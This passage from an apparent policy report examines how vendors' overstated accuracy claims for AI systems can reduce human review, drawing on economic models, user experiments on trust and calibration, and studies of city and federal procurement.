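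Even a real improvement can lead to more errors reaching the public. With a 6 percent error rate, the agency reviews everything and 1,200 errors get through. If the vendor lowers the rate to 4 percent, review would cost more than it saves, so the agency stops reviewing and all 4,000 errors get through. The total cost falls from $2.6 million to $2 million because the agency saves more on reviewers than the extra errors cost. If claimants bear much of the cost of the extra errors, the agency saves money at their expense.

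Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, worked out a more general version of this result to accompany an experiment with professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a job applicant is good or bad. A machine gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1, and good applicants tend to score higher. A number *a* measures how informative the score is. At *a* = 1 it is pure noise, and as *a* grows without limit it becomes a perfect guide. If π is the share of good applicants, then the probability that an applicant with score *s* is good, called the posterior, is:

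posterior = π × s^(a−1) ÷ (π × s^(a−1) + (1 − π) × (1 − s)^(a−1))

A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The recruiter can follow the score without effort, or make an effort that reveals the truth but subtracts *C* (between 0 and ½) from the payoff. Effort therefore guarantees a payoff of 1 − *C*. The expected payoff from following the score is the posterior if the recruiter hires and one minus the posterior if the recruiter rejects. Effort is worthwhile only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the score leaves real doubt. This is the earlier threshold rule with *d* and *L* both equal to 1.

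A more informative score pushes the recruiter's posteriors towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer applicants. Dell'Acqua proves that the joint decisions can get worse as a result. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless score, because they check everyone, or with a perfect score, because it is always right. Errors occur only in between, so the accuracy of the joint decisions is U-shaped in the quality of the machine. Dell'Acqua also proves that recruiters who underestimate the machine make better decisions, because they check applicants they would otherwise have accepted without checking.

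Overstatement has the opposite effect. The model doesn't specify numbers, but simple ones show the size of the effect. Suppose half of all applicants are good and a check costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision. On its own, a weaker machine (*a* = 2) would be wrong 25 percent of the time, and a better one (*a* = 3) would be wrong 12.5 percent of the time. The last column is the cost of checking plus the cost of errors, counting each wrong decision as 1.

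| Machine | Recruiter believes it is | Applicants checked | Wrong decisions | Total cost per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weaker | weaker | 80 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.0 |
| better | better | 41 percent | 1.6 percent | 5.6 |
| weaker | better | 50 percent | 6.3 percent | 11.3 |
| better | weaker | 73 percent | 0.1 percent | 7.4 |

For an applicant with a score of 0.8, a recruiter who correctly thinks the machine is the weaker one estimates an 80 percent chance that the applicant is good, and checks. A recruiter who has been told that the machine is the better one estimates a 94 percent chance and hires without checking, though one in five such applicants is bad.

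The real improvement raises errors from 1.0 to 1.6 percent, but it saves so much effort that the total cost falls by more than a third. A false claim of the same improvement raises errors to 6.3 percent and leaves the recruiter worse off despite the effort saved. A recruiter who underestimates the better machine makes almost no errors but wastes effort on checks. A buyer who cares only about errors would therefore want its staff to underestimate the machine, while one who also pays for their time would want them to judge its reliability accurately.

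These results depend on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua made to keep the mathematics simple. If effort only improves accuracy, the U-shaped curve becomes J-shaped, and better machines can still make joint decisions worse over some range. The second theorem depends more heavily on the assumption. Suppose a recruiter who checks an applicant ignores the score and is right only 85 percent of the time. Scepticism then makes decisions worse if it leads the recruiter to overrule a machine that is correct for about 94 percent of similar applicants. An exaggerated claim could improve decisions if it stopped people from overruling a system that was better than they were. Overstatement does the most damage where reviewers are good at finding the system's errors, and much less where they would have missed them anyway.

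### Spreading the same hours over more cases

A buyer can also cut its oversight without cutting its budget. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with a fixed number of hours who sets up each task, lets an AI system attempt it and then decides how long to review the result. Spending less time on each task lets the worker take on more tasks. A worker who judges the system correctly reviews each task less as the system improves, and more tasks succeed overall. But a worker who overestimates the system reviews too little, and the larger the overestimate, the fewer tasks succeed.

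Suppose each task takes an hour to set up and an hour's review would catch 63 percent of errors. A worker with a 40-hour week and no AI would do best to spend about 1.15 hours on each task after set-up, and would complete 12.7 tasks successfully. With a system that is right 20 percent of the time, a well-informed worker would cut that to about 0.8 hours and complete 14.2. A worker who wrongly thinks this system is right at least half the time would skip review, start 40 tasks and get 8 right, fewer than with no AI.

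In all three cases the payroll shows 40 hours, and only the review time per case would reveal the difference.

In Qi and Wang's simulations, correcting workers' overestimates of the AI always raised the firm's profit. Correcting a mild underestimate sometimes lowered profit, because the firm pays for each use of the AI and so wants more care per task than its workers would choose. Qi and Wang point out that firms often encourage overestimates instead, for instance by judging employees on how much they use AI. An inflated belief about a system may therefore come from the buyer's own management rather than the vendor.

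### Why reviewers may stop looking

In practice, the agency's reviewers make much of the decision about how much to check, although the analysis so far has treated it as the agency's decision. The reviewers may weigh the costs differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on the AI's answer or check it first. The worker's gain from checking has the same form as the threshold rule: the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of noticing the error, times the net value of correcting it, minus the effort of checking.

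Small differences between workers can lead to very different behavior in this model. A worker who is just good enough at finding errors delegates to the AI and checks its answer, while a slightly weaker one does the work by hand or passes on the AI's answer unchecked. Workers also lose less from a mistake than the institution does, so some rationally check too little even when they know exactly how reliable the AI is. Huang and colleagues then had workers believe the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65 percent. This five-point overestimate enlarged the group of workers whose use of AI left the institution worse off.

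They also show how one might estimate the share of errors a reviewer notices from real data. For one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases both with and without AI, they estimate about 9 percent. If the agency's reviewers did no better, review would be worth its cost only above an error rate of about 43 percent. The estimate is very fragile because the clinician and AI together got just one more case fully right than the AI did alone. But 80 percent may be an optimistic detection rate, and a buyer should measure its reviewers' actual rate before deciding how many to hire.

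Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system's errors become rarer, reviewers spend more of their effort confirming answers that were already right, and the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. A firm may then sensibly delay adopting the system, accept occasional failures or choose a less reliable product that keeps people engaged. Oversight is cheaper if reviewers can tell where the system is likely to fail, so error rates for each type of case would help buyers far more than a single advertised average.

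Suppose a reviewer would want at least $5 for the extra effort of checking a case carefully instead of glancing at it, and the agency pays a bonus for every case that ends up right. Careful checking raises the chance of a right answer by the error rate times the detection rate, p × d. With a 10 percent error rate and 80 percent detection, that is 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $62.50 per case to make careful checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $312.50 at a 2 percent error rate and $6,250 at 0.1 percent. The agency would owe the bonus on nearly every case, including those where the reviewer did nothing useful.

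Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if reviewers' pay depends only on whether answers turn out right, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds even for random spot checks and bonuses based on agreement between reviewers.

One solution is to plant errors. Suppose a benefits agency gives reviewers a wrong answer in 5 percent of cases and pays them $125 for each one they catch. If careful reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, they earn an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $125, or $5 per case, however rarely the AI system fails. The catch rate on planted errors also gives the agency an estimate of *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. The method works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted cases, and the agency would have to make sure none of them affected a real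 claimant.

An overstated claim can weaken these incentives even when the number of reviewers stays the same. If reviewers on the $62.50 bonus hear that the system errs 2 percent of the time, they will expect a careful check to earn them $1 for $5 worth of effort, so they will stop checking carefully. The bonus for planted errors would still work, because it doesn't depend on what reviewers believe about the system.

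### Whether buyers see through the claim

This assumes that buyers believe vendors, but experienced buyers know that salespeople exaggerate. One who hears "2 percent" from a vendor may take it to mean 10 percent and hire the reviewers anyway. If every vendor exaggerated fivefold and every buyer knew it, the exaggeration would not affect how much buyers spent on oversight. Vendors would still have to keep exaggerating, because buyers would take an honest 10 percent to mean 50.

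*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses an AI system's accuracy and price, and a user who decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into judging each case. If the user estimates accuracy correctly, the best liability rule makes the user pay for all the harm to others. The user will then pay less for a system that causes more harm, which gives the manufacturer good reason to invest in accuracy. If the user overestimates accuracy, the manufacturer can profit from the mistake and the user puts in too little effort. Making the manufacturer bear some of the liability can then improve the outcome, though not under all conditions.

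Discounting works best for a buyer who has seen how many similar systems turned out, and less well when vendors differ in how much they exaggerate. Suppose every vendor claims an error rate of 2 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent for a quarter of them. A buyer who knows this but can't tell the vendors apart expects an error rate of 4 percent, which is below the threshold, and reviews nothing. That estimate is right on average, but one buyer in four loses $2 million for lack of review. If half the vendors were exaggerating, the expected rate would be 6 percent and every buyer would review everything. Overstatement would then cause too much oversight, and the buyers of good systems would each waste $1.2 million. A vendor with a good system might distinguish itself by offering a warranty that a vendor with a bad one could not afford.

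The cheap audit would solve the problem in both cases, but only if the buyer can tell right answers from wrong ones. The city employees who asked vendors for performance figures and could not interpret the replies also had no sound basis for deciding how much to discount those figures. A buyer who bears little of the loss has no reason to work that out.

Experience does not reliably correct the mistake, partly because an agency that reviews nothing finds no errors. Qi and Wang add that an AI system's performance varies from task to task, which makes each person's experience a noisy guide, and that vendors may replace a model before its users have learned how far to trust it.

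The person who doubts a vendor's claim may not be the one who sets the budget or checks the cases. A procurement officer may privately treat "98 percent accurate" as sales talk and still copy it into the business case. The finance department may then use the figure to decide how many reviewers to fund, and the reviewers may hear it again in training.

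## Experiments on whether stated accuracy reduces checking

The experiment closest to a real review team used professional recruiters. Dell'Acqua hired 181 of them through a freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that measured numeracy, and so knew the right answer for every candidate.

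Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and told those with an AI its accuracy rate. After each of the first 12 applications, recruiters learned whether their decision was right. The table covers the last 32 applications, for which they got no such feedback. The table's figures are adjusted for differences between recruiters and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

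| | No AI | 75 percent AI | 85 percent AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53 percent | 74 percent | 85 percent |
| Right decisions | 72 percent | 75 percent | 74 percent | 85 percent |
| Ten-point accuracy score | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The two groups clicked through the applications about equally often, so the slower group seems to have thought for longer about much the same information. It also did better on a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. On this score, someone who is extremely confident gets 10 if right and 1 if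 wrong. The share of right decisions differed by only one percentage point between the groups, which is well within chance.

Dell'Acqua describes the recruiters with the better AI as falling asleep at the wheel, but the results in the table are less clear. Those recruiters took almost as long as the ones with no AI, while those with the weaker AI took about 50 percent longer, perhaps because hearing that an AI is wrong a quarter of the time prompts extra care. Recruiters who accepted everything the better AI recommended would have been right 85 percent of the time, about ten points more than the group managed, so overruling good advice lowered their accuracy considerably. The weaker AI helped experienced recruiters more than inexperienced ones, which fits the idea that checking helps only when the reviewer can find the errors.

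Dell'Acqua gave the recruiters true figures. The two groups also saw different recommendations, and both had eight rounds of feedback to learn how good their AI was. The experiment therefore shows how people work with a better AI that they also believe is better. To measure the effect of an overstated claim, a researcher has to describe the same system in different ways.

### One system, two figures

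*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large experiments in which participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results. Participants who saw no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75 percent of the time. A stated accuracy of 60 or 70 percent made no difference, and one of 90 or 95 percent raised agreement only to about 80 percent. The effect disappeared once participants learned, halfway through, how well the model had actually done.

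Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a later version of the experiment that is more useful here because some participants saw a figure that was badly wrong for their cases. The 1,224 participants each made 40 speed-dating predictions and were told that the model had been either 60 or 90 percent accurate on an earlier data set. The model's real accuracy on the first 20 cases was either 55 or 95 percent. When it was 55 percent, Rechkemmer and Yin could compare a greatly overstated label (90 percent) with a nearly correct one (60 percent) on identical predictions.

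Before participants had seen the model's results, the inflated label added 2.7 percentage points to their estimate of the chance that a prediction was right. When they had first disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often. After the first 20 cases, participants learned how many the model had got right and then did 20 more.

The next table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The "before results" column covers only the people whose model was 55 percent accurate.

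| | 90 rather than 60 percent label, before results | 90 rather than 60 percent label, after results | Seeing 95 rather than 55 percent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Trust, as participants rated it | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

On average, the label had a small effect both before and after people knew the model's results, but the results had a larger effect on every measure. Once people knew the results, the higher label made them switch more often only if the model had done well. When the model had got 11 of 20 cases right, a claim of 90 percent made little difference. An overstated claim may therefore have little effect once buyers count the system's errors on their own cases.

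In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked participants to judge whether pictures of faces were real or computer-generated, with help from a detector that was right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. A line above each picture stated the detector's accuracy. Half the participants saw the true figure, and the rest saw 90 percent in place of 60 or 60 in place of 90. Each of the four groups had 50 people, and none of them learned which answers were correct.

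| Real accuracy | Stated accuracy | Agreement with the detector | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 55.7 percent | 59.6 percent |
| 60 percent | 90 percent | 59.6 percent | 60.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 60 percent | 62.4 percent | 62.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 65.4 percent | 65.2 percent |

The higher label raised agreement by 3.9 points for the poor detector and by 3.0 for the good one. Boyd and colleagues report no significance test, but by a rough calculation from their averages and spreads, each gap would arise by chance about one time in five, and the two together about one time in fifteen. This is weak evidence, though the effect is in the same direction and about the same size as in Rechkemmer and Yin's far larger group.

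Boyd and colleagues also conclude that people could sense the detector's real quality without being told, since agreement was 6 to 7 points higher with the good detector under either label. But almost 4 points of that gap would appear even if people ignored the detector. These participants were right roughly 56 percent of the time on their own, so their answers would match the good detector's more often simply because it is right more often.

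Participants were so poor at spotting fake faces that deferring to a detector with 60 percent accuracy didn't make anyone's judgments worse, even when it was falsely labeled 90 percent accurate. Deferring to a similarly inaccurate tool is riskier for a fraud investigator who can tell good claims from bad ones.

### Inflated confidence in each answer

Many systems also attach a confidence score to each output, such as "80 percent likely to be fraud". If the scores are calibrated, the system is right on about 80 percent of the cases it scores at 80 percent. A vendor whose system gives scores that are too high overstates its reliability on every case, perhaps without knowing it.

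Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of an AI's confidence scores by asking 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for all three groups. Only its confidence scores differed, averaging 60 percent for one group, 70 for another and 80 for the third.

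Inflating the scores by ten points raised Li and colleagues' measure of "misuse", meaning reliance on the AI's wrong answers, from 28 percent to 41 percent. The AI's help improved participants' accuracy by 11.9 points with honest scores but by only 7.2 points with inflated ones, a reduction of about 40 percent in the benefit. Only 26 percent of the people who saw inflated scores recognised that the AI was overconfident. Scores that were too low did about as much harm, because people then rejected good advice.

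These effects are much larger than those of the headline label, although the overstatement was only a third as big. Rechkemmer and Yin also varied confidence scores, and found that higher scores made people believe individual predictions more but did not reliably make them follow the model more often. They suggest that a score may matter more when it is the only information about performance. Li's participants had little else to judge the model by, because they received no overall accuracy figure and no feedback. The same is true of a caseworker who sees a score beside each flag but never learns how the case turned out.

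Li and colleagues then tried to correct the problem with another 126 people. Before ten practice photographs, they told each participant whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned after each practice photograph whether the answer was right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been overall. This time 74 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and misuse fell to 32 percent. But they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers. The AI's help raised their accuracy by only 8.0 points, which is not reliably different from the earlier group's 7.2, while people with the well-calibrated AI gained 12.5 points.

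Telling participants that a figure was inflated did not have the same effect as giving them an accurate one. They trusted the AI's answers less, as well as its scores, although the answers had not got worse. They knew the scores were too high but had to work out the correct value of each one themselves. A buyer who learns that a vendor exaggerates is in much the same position, and may respond by ignoring a system that is useful for most cases.

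### When nobody gives a figure

The experiments suggest that people do not assume the worst about a system with no published accuracy, so a vendor who publishes no figure will not necessarily get the most careful buyers.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of an American television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could switch to it. The researchers picked transcripts so that the AI was right on 20, 40 or 60 percent of them, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Only some participants learned the AI's accuracy.

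In an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, people who did not know that their AI adviser was right only 20 percent of the time followed it often enough to do worse than they had on their own. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the loss. Disclosure made no difference when the adviser was right 60 percent of the time. The researchers also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be, and found that people relied too much on the poor advisers because they expected AI to be better than these advisers were, even though no vendor had told them anything. General optimism about AI can therefore have the same effect as an overstated claim, so an investigator can't assume that a buyer's trust came from the sales pitch.

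In a loan experiment by He and colleagues, 281 people each approved or rejected ten applications with advice from a system that was right on seven of them. One group saw only the advice, while another also read that the system was 75 percent accurate. The figure had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice, and the groups made the right decision 54 and 55 percent of the time. But people who saw no figure may have already assumed that the system was right about three times in four, in which case the stated figure gave the other group no reason to act differently. An inflated figure might still have had an effect.

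He and colleagues also wondered whether people fail to grasp what 75 percent means, so for another group they added a comparison, such as the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. Those participants did worse, at 48 percent. The researchers suspect that people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own skill. In a pilot without advice, participants were right only 43 percent of the time. A clearer accuracy figure is of limited use to reviewers who don't know that they are less accurate than the system.

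People are slow to lower a high opinion of a system, whatever first gave them that opinion. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and repeatedly estimated its accuracy. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Someone whose estimate should have dropped from 95 to 85 percent would typically have lowered it only to about 90.

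People's estimates of the AI's accuracy also partly carried over from one task to the next. People whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with estimates three or four points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between the tasks. These estimates strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's output. Biswas and colleagues did not test any vendor's claim, but their results suggest how a polished demonstration on an easy task could influence how closely staff check a harder one.

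### Checking and relying

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether people followed the AI, not whether they checked it. A reviewer can examine a case thoroughly and then agree with the system, or dismiss its output without checking it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and distinguish three things that researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, though a person who does this can still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. Almost all the studies measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly.

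In the speed-dating, loan, city and game-show experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Boyd and colleagues made people spend at least ten seconds on each face and mark the parts that had led to their decision. Because these participants couldn't skip the work, a stated accuracy figure could only change how much weight they gave the AI afterwards. A caseworker who sees the system's flag first can glance at the file and approve its answer, so the experiments may well understate how much a high figure reduces checking. Dell'Acqua did let recruiters choose how long to spend, and the clearest difference was in the time they took.

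An agency could also require reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the system's. This would keep the vendor's figure from affecting the checking itself, but it would slow the work. Reviewers who had heard an inflated figure might still give up a correct answer too readily when the system disagreed with them.

Vendors and employers more often use warnings. Blanchard and colleagues find the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with AI help and either a disclaimer that stayed on the screen or one of two other aids. Each aid reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at telling good advice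 from bad. Some were more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. Any sensible reviewer already knows that some of the 6,800 flagged claims are wrong, and a general warning doesn't identify which ones.

More specific information looks more promising, though there is less evidence for it. Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI tended to fail, and the participants caught more of its errors in three tasks. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A buyer who wants its staff to check well should therefore ask the vendor where the system fails, since another disclaimer would help little.

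Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts the warning usually also advertises the product, and that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted can suppress the scepticism the warning is meant to create. This is plausible, and the results with inflated labels and scores are consistent with it. But none of the 18 studies in their review varied a marketing claim and measured how much people checked afterwards. A number beside a prediction in a psychology experiment comes without the brand, salesperson and list of satisfied customers that help make advertising persuasive, but also without a vendor's obvious motive to exaggerate.

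### From one reviewer to a review budget

These participants worked individually for an hour or less and could earn a small bonus. They had no colleagues to raise doubts and no claimants who might appeal. None of them decided how many people should check a system or paid for an audit. The results apply most directly to reviewers who check one case after another. The recruiters match such reviewers best because they were doing their normal work for normal pay.

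Feedback is the difference that most clearly makes the experiments too reassuring. In several of them, participants learned within minutes how well the AI had done, and a bad result removed most of the effect of an inflated label. A benefits agency may wait years for this information or never get it. Until it does, its staff are in the position of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants before they saw any results. The label's effect on those participants was small at that point, but at the agency it would go uncorrected.

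The size of the effect gives some reason to doubt that a claim alone would lead a buyer to stop reviewing cases. Raising the stated accuracy by 30 points moved people's estimates by 2.7 points, or 9 percent of the way. For the agency in the earlier example, reviewing every case is worthwhile if the error rate is above 5 percent. Suppose the agency would otherwise expect an error rate of 10 percent, and the vendor claims 2 percent. If the agency moved its estimate 9 percent of the way towards the claim, it would expect 9.3 percent and keep reviewing every case. It would stop only if it moved more than 62.5 percent of the way.

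A vendor's accuracy claim may influence a budget office much more than it influenced Rechkemmer and Yin's participants. They could read each dater's profile, judge the prediction for themselves, and see a confidence score for every case. The person who sets the number of reviewers usually sees no cases at all, and the vendor's figure may be the only number in the file. That person also decides once for the whole caseload. A reviewer who is slightly too trusting lets through a few more errors, but a budget that falls just on the wrong side of the threshold removes the review of every case.

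To test whether stated accuracy reduces checking, researchers could describe the same fraud detector to procurement and finance officials, varying only the vendor's stated error rate. They could then ask how many reviewers the officials would fund and whether they would pay to audit 400 cases. Another group would get no error rate, to show what officials assume without one.

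## What buyers check before they sign

In a real purchase, a vendor's accuracy figure is one line in a long bid. A city department that wants an AI system usually publishes a request for proposals that sets out its requirements. Vendors respond with written bids, a committee scores them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. In some of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, the city council must also approve the contract.

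A procurement specialist showed the researchers how her city had scored bids for an earlier technology purchase. Ten employees each scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the vendor team's qualifications. They then met to discuss the scores and chose three vendors to give live demonstrations. Buyers can see what a system can do in a demonstration, but they learn little about how often it fails if the vendor picks the examples.

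Cities buy pencils and school buses by the same process. Employees said standard steps save time and help prevent corruption. But the technology staff who review new software mostly check its security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems. They tend to assume that software does what its programmers intended, so they don't normally ask how often it is wrong or whether it will work on unfamiliar data. A city can therefore sign a contract without anyone examining or even believing the vendor's accuracy claim.

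### Purchases that skip the review

Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews, rather than a count of purchases, that cities acquire most of their AI without a competitive process. Employees described many ways around the usual steps. Staff can often buy anything below a set price with a government purchasing card. One procurement director said the limit exists to "triage risk", on the view that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. Price may be a good guide to risk for school buses, but the harm an AI system can do depends on the decisions it influences, and even a free tool can influence important ones. For example, the data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free.

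A buyer can also use an existing contract, whether its own or another government's. This saves time, but the buyer often has to accept the old terms. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy an AI system that helps communities plan for natural disasters, because its officials could not have met their deadlines with a new one. Under that contract, they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. The case comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 federal purchases by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

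AI sometimes comes with software that the buyer wanted for another reason. The General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance and got a customer-service chatbot it had not asked for. Vendors also add AI to products already in use. Six of the 19 city employees said they had struggled to turn off AI features in software their cities depended on.

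A buyer using any of these routes may do no testing because nobody had to decide whether to test. In that case, correcting the vendor's accuracy figure would not change how much the buyer tests. Some cities have closed these gaps. One sends every deal with an outside company, including donations, through a central review, and another built its AI review into its online purchasing system. In a third city, however, departments could spend up to a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars without the technology department knowing.

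### Who could question a vendor

An IT director whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca works in a city that requires AI reviews. She refused a purchase when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In some other cities, the employees who ran the reviews had doubts but no power to refuse a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

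Authority also does little to help people who don't know what to ask. Staff in cities without AI standards often didn't know, and sales representatives considerably influenced what these staff thought AI could do. Those who did ask often didn't get a usable answer. Three employees said vendors refused to break down accuracy by demographic group. Others received figures they couldn't interpret, and the guidance available to them deliberately left each city to decide what error rate it would accept.

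Some vendors were much more open. One told a city about the limitations of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

Vendors often supplied no performance results after the sale either. Four of the employees evaluated systems themselves, and one of them had to help invent measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor offered no guidance. Seven others thought the vendor should monitor and audit performance. A buyer who holds that view may spend little on testing, no matter how accurate the vendor says the system is.

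The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when cities were just starting to set rules for AI, so some cities have probably improved since. But the researchers found participants through professional contacts and ended up with mostly large cities. Employees of the smaller cities felt less prepared, so the typical American town may well be worse at questioning vendors than the cities studied.

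### What vendors write when buyers ask

The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, created its AI FactSheet to help buyers who don't know what to ask. The form contains 23 open-ended questions for vendors about how a system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies use it, and the coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms, some of them not public, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

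Two of the researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on a published transparency scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. But 21 forms included no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

Vendors that gave numbers usually said little about the test behind them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and others described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None used a public data set, so buyers could not repeat a vendor's test or compare vendors on the same cases.

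Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would want to know that figure, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the faster reports contain. The claim could also directly weaken oversight if a manager budgets for the whole time saving and leaves no time to check the reports.

The interviews help explain these answers. Because the registry is public, several vendors treated the form partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also worried that competitors would learn their methods from the registry or through public-records requests. Many build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data that company used to train it.

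These are better reasons for withholding training data and methods than for withholding test results. A vendor can report that its product got 40 of 500 cases wrong without revealing how the product works, and it can run that test on a model it did not build. Some vendors may fear that buyers would misread the result or that rivals would use it against them. Others may never have run a test, or may have run one and got poor results.

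Buyers did not always ask for more detail. One city finance specialist said, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works," and wanted to know only how it would solve the problem. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'", and the agency and the vendor then improved the system together. The researchers recommend that governments combine the form with pilots, independent audits or their own tests.

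Most of these forms contained no accuracy figure, so they couldn't have misled buyers with an inflated one. But buyers weren't necessarily sceptical. If officials expect AI to be good, as participants in the game-show experiment did, a vendor with a weak system loses little by leaving the accuracy question blank.

### Scarce experts in federal agencies

Officials at all five federal agencies that GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists, even though federal agencies have far more money than most cities. Department of Veterans Affairs staff who were buying a system to speed up benefit decisions struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Buyers without that expertise may not favor the more accurate system even if every bidder reports its accuracy honestly.

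Buyers can also lose what they learn about a system's weaknesses if they don't record it. FEMA officials found that a system for assessing disaster damage from images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA later decided to use the vendor for another 12 months. Other FEMA staff who use the same contract may have to rediscover these problems or rely on the vendor to mention them. GAO recommended that four agencies require officials to record such lessons, and all four agreed.

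The Defense Department's Maven program shows that a buyer can improve. Its early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors accountable. They later brought in computer scientists and testing specialists, and gave several vendors small contracts to try out their systems before making larger purchases. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

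GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they can't show how common these problems are. Its report also does not compare what vendors claimed with what agencies spent on checking. It gives good evidence that a lack of expertise and the terms of contracts limited testing, but almost no evidence on whether vendors' accuracy claims also limited it.

### Which hospitals test

In 2023, about 65 percent of American hospitals surveyed used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. Only 44 percent had tested for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025).

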